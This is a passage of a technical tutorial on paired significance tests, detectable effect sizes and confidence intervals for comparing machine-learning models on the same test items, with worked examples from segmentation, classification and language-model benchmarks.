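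| Rank by size | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

The *sign test* uses only the direction of each difference. Its null hypothesis is that each model is equally likely to win an item that isn't tied, so the wins should behave like fair coin tosses. The pretrained network won seven of eight images. Of the 256 possible sequences of eight tosses, nine have at least seven heads and nine have at least seven tails, so p = 18/256 ≈ 0.07.

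The sign test assumes only that the items are independent. It also gives an easily understood estimate, the share of items won, which is 7/8 or 87.5%. The probability of superiority was only 0.56 for the same scores because it compares scores on different images. Someone who wants to know which network will do better on the next scan needs the share of items won. The weakness of the sign test is that it counts a win by 0.01 as much as a win by 0.30.

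The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the order of the differences by size. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and separately adds up the ranks of the positive differences (W+) and the negative ones (W−). The single negative difference is the smallest, so W− = 1 and W+ = 35. Under the null hypothesis, every pattern of plus and minus signs is equally likely. Two of the 256 patterns give a W− of 1 or less and two give a W+ of 1 or less, so p = 4/256 ≈ 0.016. The Mann-Whitney test gave p = 0.72 for the same sixteen numbers.

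The null hypothesis of the signed-rank test is that the differences are symmetric around zero. The corresponding estimate is the *pseudo-median*, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. Eight differences give 36 averages, and their median here is 0.045. Of the 36 averages, 35 are positive, which equals W+. When the differences are symmetric around some value, the mean, the median and the pseudo-median all equal that value.

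If the differences between paired scores aren't symmetric, the signed-rank test can reject when the means are equal. Suppose a new network gains 0.01 on 90 images out of 100 and loses 0.09 on the other ten. Its mean Dice score hasn't changed, but the test gives a p-value far below 0.001 in favour of the new network, because using ranks reduces the weight of the ten large losses. A model that improves slightly on ordinary cases and fails on a few would produce this kind of pattern. Researchers often choose the signed-rank test because their scores don't follow a bell curve, but skewed differences are a problem for this test too.

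The usual procedure discards items on which the two models tie. The statistician John Pratt showed that this can cause worse results to produce a lower p-value. In one of his examples the thirteen differences are 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. With the zero discarded, the one-sided p-value is 0.017. Lowering every difference by half a point should weaken the evidence, but the zero becomes a small loss, the sample grows from twelve differences to thirteen, and p falls to 0.013. Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences, then leaving their ranks out of the sums.

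Ranking the differences between rubric scores assumes that a rise from 1 to 2 is comparable in size to a rise from 3 to 4. If the scores show only which answer is better, not by how much, the sign test is safer.

A small number of pairs also limits how low the p-value can go. With n pairs, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided signed-rank test is 2/2ⁿ. For five pairs that is 0.0625, so five pairs can never give a significant result at the 0.05 level. *GraphNetz* (2026), which compares graph neural networks over ten paired runs, gives the minimum for ten pairs as 1/512, or about 0.002. That is low enough for a single test, but with 26 or more comparisons a Bonferroni correction at the 0.05 level requires an even smaller p-value, so no result could be significant.

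### Tests of the average difference

The natural way to test a claim that one model has a higher mean score is to test the mean difference, as the *sign-flip permutation test* does. If the models are interchangeable, their labels on any one item are arbitrary, and swapping them turns a difference of +0.04 into −0.04. The test flips the sign of each item's difference at random, records the mean, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

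With eight images, all 256 patterns can be checked. Four of them give a mean at least as extreme as the observed one, so p = 0.016. This equals the signed-rank result only because the sizes of the differences happen to be exactly 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.08, which makes them proportional to their ranks. For larger test sets, random flips give an approximate p-value. *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval* (Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic, 2019) gives a formula by which 10,000 flips estimate a p-value of 0.05 to within about 0.002.

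The *paired t-test* divides the mean difference by its standard error. Here the result is 4.25/1.03 ≈ 4.1, and a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom gives p ≈ 0.004. The 95% interval for the gain is 1.8 to 6.7 Dice points. The test assumes that the mean difference follows a bell curve. This is true if the individual differences do, and approximately true in most other cases when there are enough items. Eight images are too few to check this assumption.

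Changing one score shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose the pretrained network had failed on image 6, scoring 0.49 instead of 0.78. The difference between the two models on that image would then be −0.30.

| Test | p, original scores | p, with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Signed-rank | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Sign-flip on the mean | 0.016 | 0.98 |
| Paired t | 0.004 | 0.89 |
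| Mann-Whitney | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The pretrained network still wins seven images, and the pseudo-median is still 0.045, but the network's mean advantage has dropped from 4.25 points to 0.6. A researcher who tries all five tests and reports the smallest p-value is choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data. The researcher should choose it beforehand, based on the model's purpose. The mean is the right target if a bad failure should count for more than a slight loss.

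*From Zero to Hero* (2026), a paper on detecting outliers in tables of data, uses the sign-flip test with whole data sets as the units. It chooses this test because the sign test discards the size of the differences, while the signed-rank test discards part of that information and assumes symmetry. But the sign-flip test also strictly requires symmetry, since flipping signs is justified only if +0.04 and −0.04 are equally likely under the null hypothesis. Its practical advantage is that, as the number of items grows, it becomes a reliable test of the mean even without symmetry, while the signed-rank test doesn't. In the example with 90 small gains and ten large losses, the sign-flip test gives p = 1.

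Urbano and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of these tests. They worked on search engines, where an item is a search topic and a typical test set has about 50. They built statistical models from the results of real systems to generate new topics with known true means, and computed more than 500 million p-values for sets of 25, 50 and 100 topics. The t-test and the permutation test behaved almost identically and kept their false positive rates at the chosen level. The researchers recommend the t-test because it is simpler, and advise dropping the signed-rank and sign tests as unreliable. This advice applies when the aim is to detect a difference in means, which is how they judged every test. The sign and signed-rank tests measure something else when the differences are skewed.

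In the simulations, a bootstrap test that shifts the observed differences to have a mean of zero and then resamples them produced too many small p-values, especially with few topics. Chandrahas's library offers both this kind of test and the permutation test, and the permutation test is the better choice for a few hundred items or fewer. Urbano and colleagues also counted significant results that favored the wrong system. These made up as much as 2% of tests when topic sets were small or measures were coarse.

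### Right or wrong: McNemar's test

Suppose the models from the first section, with 150 and 158 right answers out of 200, had answered the same 200 questions. The totals can hide very different patterns. One possibility is:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 147 | 3 |
| **A wrong** | 11 | 39 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the *discordant items*, which one model gets right and the other gets wrong. It leaves out the 147 questions that both models get right and the 39 that both get wrong, because these don't help distinguish the models. If the models have the same accuracy, the 14 discordant items should split about evenly, but they split 11 to 3. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c) = 64/14 ≈ 4.6, and a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives p ≈ 0.03.

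The unpaired test gave p = 0.34 for the same totals. If the two models' errors were unrelated, about 71 questions would be discordant, and McNemar's test would also give p = 0.34. With 32 discordant questions, split 20 to 12, it gives p = 0.16. The gap is four points in each case, but it is stronger evidence of a difference when the models disagree on fewer questions. For the 11-to-3 split, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 points, compared with −4 to 12 for separate test sets.

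The chi-square distribution is an approximation, and three other forms of the test are common. The exact form treats the discordant items as coin tosses, as the sign test does. The *mid-p* form subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. The continuity-corrected form subtracts 1 from the gap between the counts before squaring it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the forms across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs each. The last column gives the average false positive rate at a 5% cut-off.

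| Form | p for a split of 11 to 3 | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.033 | 4.3% |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | 0.061 | 1.9% |
| Exact | 0.057 | 2.0% |
| Mid-p | 0.035 | 3.5% |

The plain chi-square form exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, with a highest rate of 5.4%. The mid-p form never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend these two forms and advise against reporting the exact and continuity-corrected forms, because both miss too many real differences. One of their medical examples, a study of 21 children before and after a transplant, has the same seven-to-one split as the eight images. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, and the mid-p test gives 0.039. The clinical-AI review *TRIAGE* also tends to favour mid-p for small and moderate samples.

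Software may not follow this advice. Chandrahas's library uses the exact form below 25 discordant items and the continuity-corrected form at 25 or more, so it always applies one of the two forms that Fagerland and colleagues advise against. Both are conservative, but a reader who sees "McNemar, p = 0.06" should check which form produced it.

Williams gives a real example in which a graph neural network and a large language model each had to pick the natural sentence in each of 216 pairs of sentences mixing Turkish and English. The language model alone was right on 64 pairs and the graph network alone on 30, which gives p = 0.0007 even with the continuity correction. Of the ten other language combinations, only Danish and English had a p-value below 0.05, and only slightly. A Bonferroni correction for the eleven tests would lower the cut-off to about 0.0045, and only the Turkish result would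 pass.

For 0/1 scores, the other paired tests add little to McNemar's test. Once ties are dropped, all the differences have the same size, so ranking them changes nothing, and the exact sign, signed-rank and sign-flip tests all give the exact McNemar p-value. A result in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), which computed the range of leaderboard ranks compatible with the data, is consistent with this. Replacing the paired t-test with the signed-rank test left the ranges unchanged when the units were single observations or variants of a prompt. The ranges changed only when the units were whole subjects, whose scores are averages and can differ by varying amounts.

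The unit of analysis matters as much in paired tests as in unpaired ones. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) measured how much a model's answers to 53 linguistic puzzles get worse when part of the context is missing. It applied the signed-rank test to the puzzle scores and McNemar's test to the individual questions. Each test suits its type of score, but questions about the same puzzle share a context, so one unlucky deletion can turn several answers wrong at once, and McNemar's test counts each as separate evidence. The signed-rank test on the 53 puzzles is therefore more trustworthy.

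### A Mann-Whitney test on shared kidney scans

In *Robust Renal Mass Segmentation on CT*, De Boer, Häntze and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Renal-Net to outline kidneys and the tumours and cysts in them. They compared it with two public models, TotalSegmentator, which outlines many organs, and the BAMF model, which specialises in kidney tumours. One test set had 50 scans from a Dutch hospital, 20 of them with healthy kidneys. Another had 28 scans from a public American collection, and the largest had 1,510 scans from a hospital in Berlin. In each comparison, the models outlined the same scans.

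The researchers nevertheless used the Mann-Whitney test on the Dice scores, arguing that it has greater power because it works on the full score distributions instead of average ranks. But the U statistic depends only on ranks, and when both models are scored on the same scans and their scores are positively correlated, the test loses power by ignoring the pairing, as it did in the eight-image example.

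The choice of test probably did little harm to the study's main result. On scans with tumours or cysts, Renal-Net's Dice scores were significantly higher in every comparison (p < 0.001 after correction for multiple tests), and a significant result is more convincing when the test is too cautious.

The Berlin scans have a different problem, because the 1,510 scans came from only 917 patients. A test that treats the scans as independent will therefore reject the null hypothesis too easily. The two errors bias the p-values in opposite directions, and the published p-values don't show which error is larger. Averaging each patient's differences and running a paired test on the 917 averages would avoid both.

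The test was also *one-sided*, so it could detect only that Renal-Net was better. On the 20 healthy scans, TotalSegmentator had the higher mean Dice score, 0.95 against 0.93. The study correctly reports that Renal-Net did not significantly outperform it there, but a two-sided paired test could have shown whether Renal-Net was worse, which would be useful to know for a tool that will also be used on healthy kidneys.

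A signed-rank test wouldn't have been ideal for the Berlin scans either. Renal-Net's mean Dice score for tumours and cysts was 0.83, against 0.81 for the BAMF model. At the 5th percentile, among the hardest scans, the scores were 0.53 and 0.39, and at the 95th both models scored 0.95. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a minority of difficult scans, which would skew the differences. With 917 patients, a paired t-test or a sign-flip test on the patient averages would test the mean gain more directly.

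*TotalSegmentator MRI* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared a new version of TotalSegmentator, trained on both MRI and CT scans, with the CT original. On 89 CT scans, the original had a Dice score of 0.970 and the new version 0.966, and the signed-rank test gave p < 0.001. A paired test can therefore detect a difference as small as 0.004 on fewer than a hundred scans. The researchers sensibly described the new model as almost matching the old one. They reported a pseudo-median with a 95% interval for each model, which suits the test, but an interval for the difference between the models would have been even more useful.

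### Comparing F1 and AUROC on the same items

None of these tests applies directly to F1 or AUROC, which have no per-item scores. Keller, Bengio and Wong explain that the difference between two F1 scores can't be written as a sum over the items, because both the numerator and the denominator depend on which items the models flag. Two methods work for almost any such metric.

The sign-flip test can be adapted to metrics without per-item values, such as F1, by randomly swapping the two models' outputs. For each item, the computer exchanges the models' predictions with 50% probability. It then recalculates both F1 scores on the full test set and records the difference. After many rounds, the p-value is the share of recorded differences at least as large as the observed one.

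In the earlier example, 20 of the 200 comments are abusive. Model A catches 14 of them and raises 6 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.70. Suppose model B catches 17 and raises 5, for an F1 of 0.81, and the two models disagree on only ten comments. Of the five abusive ones, B catches four and A one. Of the five harmless ones, A flags three and B two. Swapping the models' outputs can change the F1 gap only on these ten comments, which leaves 1,024 possible arrangements. In 232 of them the gap is at least as large as the observed one, so p ≈ 0.23. The 11-point gap in F1 depends on only a handful of comments, so it is less decisive than it looks in a table of results.

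The null hypothesis of the swapping test is that the two models are interchangeable, which is stronger than saying that their F1 scores are equal. A model with high precision and low recall can have the same F1 as one with low precision and high recall. A small p-value therefore supports the claim that the models differ, but a confidence interval for the difference in F1 better supports a claim about F1.

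The *paired bootstrap* tests a difference in F1 by resampling the test items, keeping both models' outputs for each item together. If the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, the difference counts as significant. In experiments by Keller, Bengio and Wong, this test had more power than tests on the error rate but was slightly too lenient, especially on small test sets. On a few hundred items with few positives, a bootstrap interval that barely excludes zero is weak evidence.

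Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, found few formal tests for comparing two F1 scores. They mention the swapping approach and a large-sample test for paired designs by Takahashi and colleagues. Their own method calculates the distribution of the difference exactly, but it assumes that the two classifiers' predictions are independent even when they are tested on the same data. When two models tend to misclassify the same comments, this assumption usually makes the result too cautious, as with the unpaired test.

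*DeLong's test* compares two AUROCs and allows for pairing. For each positive item, it finds the share of negative items that score lower under each model and subtracts model B's share from model A's. For each negative item, it does the same with the share of positive items that score higher. The squared standard error of the difference in AUROC is the variance of the first set of differences divided by the number of positives, plus the variance of the second set divided by the number of negatives. The difference in AUROC divided by its standard error then has roughly a normal distribution. This approximation can be poor when a test set of 200 items has only 20 positives, because the first variance then comes from only 20 numbers. The Brunner-Munzel test uses the same kind of shares to compare two independent groups.

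Swapping outputs also works for AUROC if both models' outputs are on the same scale. If one model gives probabilities and the other gives unbounded scores, the outputs should first be replaced by their ranks within each model.

All these tests assume that the pairs are independent, but in *cross-validation* they are not. Researchers divide the data into, for example, ten parts called folds, and train ten times, each time testing on the part left out. The training sets overlap, so the results from different folds are related. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 210 studies in leading journals that tested such results, and 97% of them did not account for this dependence. In simulations with ten folds and no real difference, the paired t-test and the signed-rank test gave false positives about 19% of the time,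 and DeLong's test reached 21% on one data set. Using the individual items instead of the fold averages raised the rate from 24% to 38% on another data set.

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of classifiers for Reddit comments that respond to misinformation, compares models with a signed-rank test on five fold-level F1 scores and with a permutation test that swaps predictions on all 900 comments. A two-sided signed-rank test on five folds can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if one model wins every fold. The permutation test has far more power, but the fine-tuned models' predictions come from five training runs on overlapping data, so its p-values are probably too small if the claim is that fine-tuning is the better method.

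### Choosing a test

The table assumes independent items. When several items come from one patient, puzzle or video, the per-item scores should be averaged within each group before testing. For F1 and AUROC, the bootstrap should resample whole groups.

| Scores and design | Test | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, same items | McNemar (mid-p) | Do the models have different accuracies? |
| Dice or similar, same items | Paired t or sign-flip | Do the mean scores differ? |
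| Dice or similar, same items, roughly symmetric differences | Signed-rank | Is the typical difference (the pseudo-median) zero? |
| Rubric marks, same items | Sign test | Does one model win more items than the other? |
| F1, same items | Swapped outputs, with a paired bootstrap interval | Do the models differ, and by how much in F1? |
| AUROC, same items | DeLong or paired bootstrap | Does one model separate positives from negatives better? |
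| Dice or rubric marks, different items | Brunner-Munzel or Mann-Whitney | Does a random score from one model tend to exceed one from the other? |

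## How small a difference a few hundred items can show

Even the right test will miss a real difference if the test set is too small. It helps to know the smallest difference the test would probably find, called the *minimum detectable effect*. This is usually calculated for 80% power at the 5% level, which means that if the true difference were this large, four experiments in five would give p < 0.05.

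### Right or wrong answers

Suppose two models answer the same n items. Subtracting A's score from B's on each item gives +1 if only B is right, −1 if only A is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is the gap in accuracy. Let d be the share of discordant items. If the models are equally accurate, the differences have variance d, so the gap has a standard error of √(d/n). (A true gap of δ lowers the variance to d − δ², which makes little difference when the gap is small.)

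A gap is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap of exactly that size is not enough for good power, because the measured gap would fall below the threshold half the time. Raising the power from 50% to 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors, since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives

smallest detectable gap ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(d/n) = 2.8 × √(d/n).

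| Discordant items | 150 items | 300 items | 500 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 points | 5.1 points | 4.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 10.2 points | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 12.5 points | 8.9 points | 6.9 points | 4.8 points |

If 20% of 300 items are discordant, the models disagree on about 60. With a true gap of 7.2 points, B wins about 41 of these and A about 19. The narrowest split that gives p < 0.05 in McNemar's test is 38 to 22, a measured gap of 5.3 points.

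Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many items. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of items, a test needs about 3,900 items to detect a gap of two points and about 15,700 to detect a gap of one point.

A pilot can estimate the share of discordant items, which the models' accuracies also limit. Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of items. They would disagree on 18% if their errors were unrelated, but in practice they usually disagree on fewer. Two models that are each 60% accurate would disagree on 48% if their errors were unrelated. A test can therefore detect a smaller gap when both models are highly accurate, but such models also have less room to improve.

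Both effects appear in *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026), where a model must send each of 322 customer-support messages, in 12 languages, to one of three departments. *PolyRoute* uses the same formula with a stricter cut-off of 1%, which raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.42, and concludes that the set can't separate top systems less than about four points apart. The best system makes 11 errors (96.6% accuracy), and four others are statistically tied with it. To beat it in an exact McNemar test at the 1% level, a new system would have to correct at least eight of those errors, even if it added no new ones. The labels also limit the comparison, since a second language model disagreed with them on nine of the 322 messages.

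Khan and K S also tested the systems on 156 messages that mix languages or use a non-native script. An English model scored 85% and a multilingual one 79%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.134). If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the messages, the true gap would have to be about ten points for a test set of this size to detect it reliably.

Researchers often report gains much smaller than this. The median gain in the MICCAI medical-imaging papers is one point. Suppose a new classifier corrects 1% of the old one's answers and spoils none, which is the most favourable way to gain one point. Even the mid-p form of McNemar's test then needs at least five corrected images to find a significant difference at the 5% level, and a test set of 500 images, the median for classification in those papers, contains that many only 56% of the time. No paired test on 500 images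 can therefore reach 80% power for a one-point gain in accuracy at that level.

Splitting a test set into categories makes the smallest detectable gap much larger. PolyRoute has 21 to 30 messages per language, so if 20% of them are discordant, the detectable gap within one language is about 24 points at the 5% level. Bowyer and colleagues point out that researchers often divide large benchmarks into sub-tasks too, and the size of the whole benchmark is then a poor guide to the precision of each part. LiveBench averages 55 questions per task, so its detectable gap within one task is about 17 points.

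### Dice and other continuous scores

For continuous scores, the standard deviation of the paired differences, s, takes the place of √d:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × s/√n.

If each network's Dice scores have a standard deviation of 0.16 and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8, then s is about 0.10. With 300 images, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.10/√300 ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 Dice points. This is much smaller than the 7.2 points for right-or-wrong answers, because most paired Dice differences are small, while a discordant item always counts as a difference of 1.

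With 62 images, the median test-set size for segmentation in the medical-imaging papers, the detectable difference is 3.6 Dice points. Detecting a one-point gain would require s below 0.03. An s that small is plausible for two versions of the same network but unlikely for two quite different ones.

Some researchers express the difference in units of s, so they don't need to know s in advance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that stand in for survey respondents, gives the smallest detectable effect as 0.28 standard deviations for 100 pairs and 0.34 for 67, which matches the formula. Comparing all 37 models in the audit with each other takes 666 tests, and correcting for them raises the smallest detectable effect at 100 pairs from 0.28 to 0.48. Detecting an effect of 0.28 after the correction would take nearly three times as many pairs.

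The same calculation helps interpret a non-significant result. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of drift between language models that use a persistent memory, used 172 pairs to measure the effect of disambiguation on a drift score. The difference was 0.009 (95% interval −0.014 to 0.033; paired t-test, p = 0.46). The smallest detectable difference was about 0.033, nearly four times the observed one. The paper reasonably concludes that the data are consistent with a small effect or none.

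The paper also estimates that detecting an effect of the observed size would take 10 to 15 times as many pairs. That estimate is less reliable because it treats 0.009 as the true effect, which, given the interval, could be several times larger or have the opposite sign. It is better to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Showing that two models are equivalent requires a separate sample-size calculation.

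Language models often give different answers to the same question, which adds noise to the comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example by Miller (2024) in which sampling more answers per question lowered the detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. We can reproduce those figures by assuming 200 questions, a variance of 1/9 across questions in the true difference between the models, and a variance of 1/6 in each model's repeated answers to one question. With one answer per question, the detectable difference is 2.8 × √((1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6)/200), or 13.2 points. With ten answers, both values of 1/6 shrink to 1/60, and the detectable difference falls to 7.5 points.

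Even with unlimited answers per question, the smallest detectable gap would be 6.6 points, because the 200 questions are only a sample. Repeated answers also come from the same trained model, so they don't measure how retraining the model would change the result.

### Picking the better model takes fewer items than proving it

Someone who has to choose one of two models today may not need a significant result. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors, the better model leads on the test set 80% of the time, whereas a significance test needs a gap of 2.8 standard errors for 80% power. With 250 items, 20% of them discordant, those gaps are 2.4 and 7.9 points.

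*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measured how often small subsets of a benchmark rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. It used the results of several hundred language models on large benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question version of the MMLU exam. Subsets of about 250 randomly chosen questions correctly ranked models two points apart at least 80% of the time, close to what the formula predicts.

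They also tested methods that choose the questions deliberately, using the results of up to 300 other models. These methods can help a lot when there are only ten questions. On MMLU, ten random questions ranked two models reliably only if the models were 20 points apart, while ten questions chosen by one of these methods did so at 12.5 points. With 250 questions, random selection was about as good.

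Similar models are harder to rank. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, about half of the pairs differed by five points or less on MMLU-Pro, and no subset of 25 questions could rank those pairs reliably.

*Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models perceive music, reports experimentally derived detectable differences of 8 points for 150 items, 6 for 300 and 3 for 750. These are somewhat smaller than the formula gives when 20% of items are discordant. They don't apply to a single test set, because at each size the researchers drew ten random subsets and ran a paired t-test on the ten accuracies, which uses far more data than one subset. The researchers also required every pair of models to differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than 80% power for one pair. These two choices have opposite effects on the detectable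 difference, so the rough agreement with the formula may be partly a coincidence.

### Why significant gains on small test sets are too large

When power is low, significant results also tend to overstate the true gap. Suppose B is truly two points better than A, and the test set has 300 items with 20% discordant. The standard error is 2.6 points, so a measured gap must reach about 5.1 points to be significant. Any significant result would therefore overstate the true gap by a factor of at least 2.5.

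The table shows the average outcome for four true gaps on this test set, assuming that the measured gap follows a bell curve.

| True gap | Power | Average size of significant gaps | Exaggeration | Significant results favouring the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7% | 6.1 points | 6.1 times | 14% |
| 2 points | 12% | 6.3 points | 3.2 times | 3% |
| 5 points | 49% | 7.1 points | 1.4 times | almost none |
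| 7.2 points | 80% | 8.1 points | 1.1 times | almost none |

With a few hundred test items, statistically significant gaps average six or seven points whether the true gap is one point or five. The true gap mainly determines how often a significant result appears.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this a *Type M* (magnitude) error, and a significant result in the wrong direction a *Type S* (sign) error. The University of Virginia Library's *Assessing Type S and Type M Errors* computes the exaggeration by simulating many replications of a study with a known true effect, then dividing the average absolute size of the significant estimates by that effect. In its example, the significant estimates are on average 8.3 times as large as the true effect.

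In *Type S and M errors*, Collins uses an example by Gelman and colleagues in which the true effect is at most 2 points and the standard error is 8. A significant estimate has to be about 16 points, eight times the true effect, and has a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction. A paired comparison on about 30 items with 20% discordant also has a standard error of 8 points.

Card, Henderson and colleagues made this argument for language tasks in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020). They reanalysed existing papers, leaderboard submissions and human evaluations, and found that underpowered experiments were widespread. They concluded that small-sample comparisons could hardly provide reliable evidence of an improvement, and that statistically significant improvements would probably exaggerate the true effect or get its direction wrong. They recommended larger test sets, simple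 power analyses, and more sharing of code, data and experimental details.

Yauney and colleagues later adapted the idea to small subsets of benchmarks, and Khan and K S published the resolution of their test set along with the leaderboard. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) applies it to quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. The paper argues that comparisons between quantized and full-precision models are routinely underpowered and that researchers should state the detectable effect for their number of items. Underpowered tests are especially tempting here because developers hope to find no difference, and a small test set makes that result more likely.

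Exaggerated results also lead later studies to use too few items. Suppose a paper reports a significant gain of 6.3 points when the true gain is two points. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 20% of items, a second team planning for 80% power to detect a 6.3-point gain will use about 400 items. Its power to detect the true gain is about 14%, so it will probably fail to replicate the result even though the model is better. It would need about 3,900 items for 80% power.

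### Intervals that are too narrow

A confidence interval helps readers avoid reading too much into one result, but only if it is wide enough. A method's *coverage* is the share of its intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage with simulated test results, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 test sets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the textbook 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval had coverage close to 95% at every size.

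The textbook interval fails because it estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy. A model that gets 20 out of 20 items right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval contains only 100%. The bootstrap has the same problem, since every resampled test set also has 20 correct answers. The Wilson interval includes every true accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/N) of the observed one. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval, which comes from treating all accuracies as equally likely and then updating on the results, also starts at 84%.

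Arawjo ran a similar study for test sets of 15 to 100 items and added data from real benchmarks, drawing small samples from large sets of results and treating the full set as the truth. The paired comparison of two models on right-or-wrong items gave these coverage rates:

| Method | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real, 15 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (percentile) bootstrap | 62.9% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 95.5% |
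| Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method | 98.6% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.8% |

No variant of the bootstrap reached 95% on the simulated data, even with 100 items, but most did on the real data. The simulations deliberately included awkward cases, such as models that almost never disagree or are nearly always right, so they probably understate how well the bootstrap works on a typical benchmark. But these cases do occur in practice, especially when comparing two strong models.

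The *Bonett-Price interval* is easy to compute. If b items favour B and c favour A, it adds one to each count and two to the number of items. With p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2), the interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/(n + 2)).

For the earlier example of 200 questions with an 11-to-3 split, this interval runs from 0.1 to 7.8 points, compared with 0.4 to 7.6 for the textbook interval.

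Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price to the Bayesian method because it had better worst-case coverage (91.7% against 89.0%), gave fewer false positives and runs much faster. The Bayesian method found real differences somewhat more often, 24% of the time against 20% for Bonett-Price. Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method gets worse above about 125 items. This may be because of how Bowyer and colleagues compute it. Their program draws 10,000 candidate values at random and weights each by how well it fits the data. As the test set grows, fewer candidates fit well, so the interval depends on fewer of them.

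Both studies find that the textbook and bootstrap intervals are too narrow for right-or-wrong scores on small test sets, and that the Wilson interval is a good choice for a single model. Their findings differ mainly on paired comparisons. Neither study's main simulations go above 100 items, so finding what holds at 200 to 500 takes some further calculation.

At these sizes, how reliable a confidence interval for a single model is depends on the model's accuracy. With 300 items and a true accuracy of 95%, the textbook 95% interval contains the true accuracy 92.6% of the time and the Wilson interval 95.5%. At a true accuracy of 75%, the textbook interval's coverage is close to 95%. The textbook interval does worse for a highly accurate model because such a model makes few errors, and the number of errors matters more here than the number of items.

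For a paired comparison, the number of discordant items matters in the same way. Suppose two models disagree on only four of 300 items, and B wins all four. The bootstrap interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 points, which excludes zero and so suggests a significant gain. But if the models were equally good, one of them would still win all four disagreements one time in eight. The Bonett-Price interval, from −0.3 to 2.9 points, includes zero and better reflects this uncertainty. With 60 discordant items out of 300, the two methods give almost the same interval, so there is little reason not to use Bonett-Price throughout.

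Continuous scores cause less trouble. In Arawjo's simulations of paired scores between 0 and 1, the bootstrap interval contained the true value 91.7% of the time with 15 items and 94.5% with 100. A t-interval on the paired differences contained it about 95% of the time at every size. With a few hundred Dice scores, either method should be adequate for the mean, unless a handful of large failures dominate the differences.

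F1 remains difficult at these sizes because it ignores the harmless items that the model correctly leaves alone. Bowyer and colleagues give an approximate formula for its standard error:

√(F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1)/(2TP + FP + FN)),

where TP is the number of true cases found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of cases missed. The earlier model that caught 14 of 20 abusive comments with 6 false alarms has an F1 of 0.70 and a standard error of 0.08. Its interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.86. Its accuracy on the same 200 comments is 94%, with a standard error of less than 0.02.

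In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for F1 were also too narrow. Their Bayesian alternative adds one to each of the four counts (including the correctly ignored items), draws thousands of plausible sets of proportions from the resulting distribution, and computes F1 for each. The interval is the middle 95% of these values.

### Items that come in groups

All these calculations assume independent items, but questions about the same passage, or neighbouring slices of the same CT scan, tend to get similar scores. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this similarity as the correlation between the scores of two items from the same group. It is 0 if the grouping doesn't matter and 1 if all items in a group have the same score.

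Suppose each group has m items, and each score has variance σ². The variance of a group's average contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ICC × σ². It therefore works out at

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

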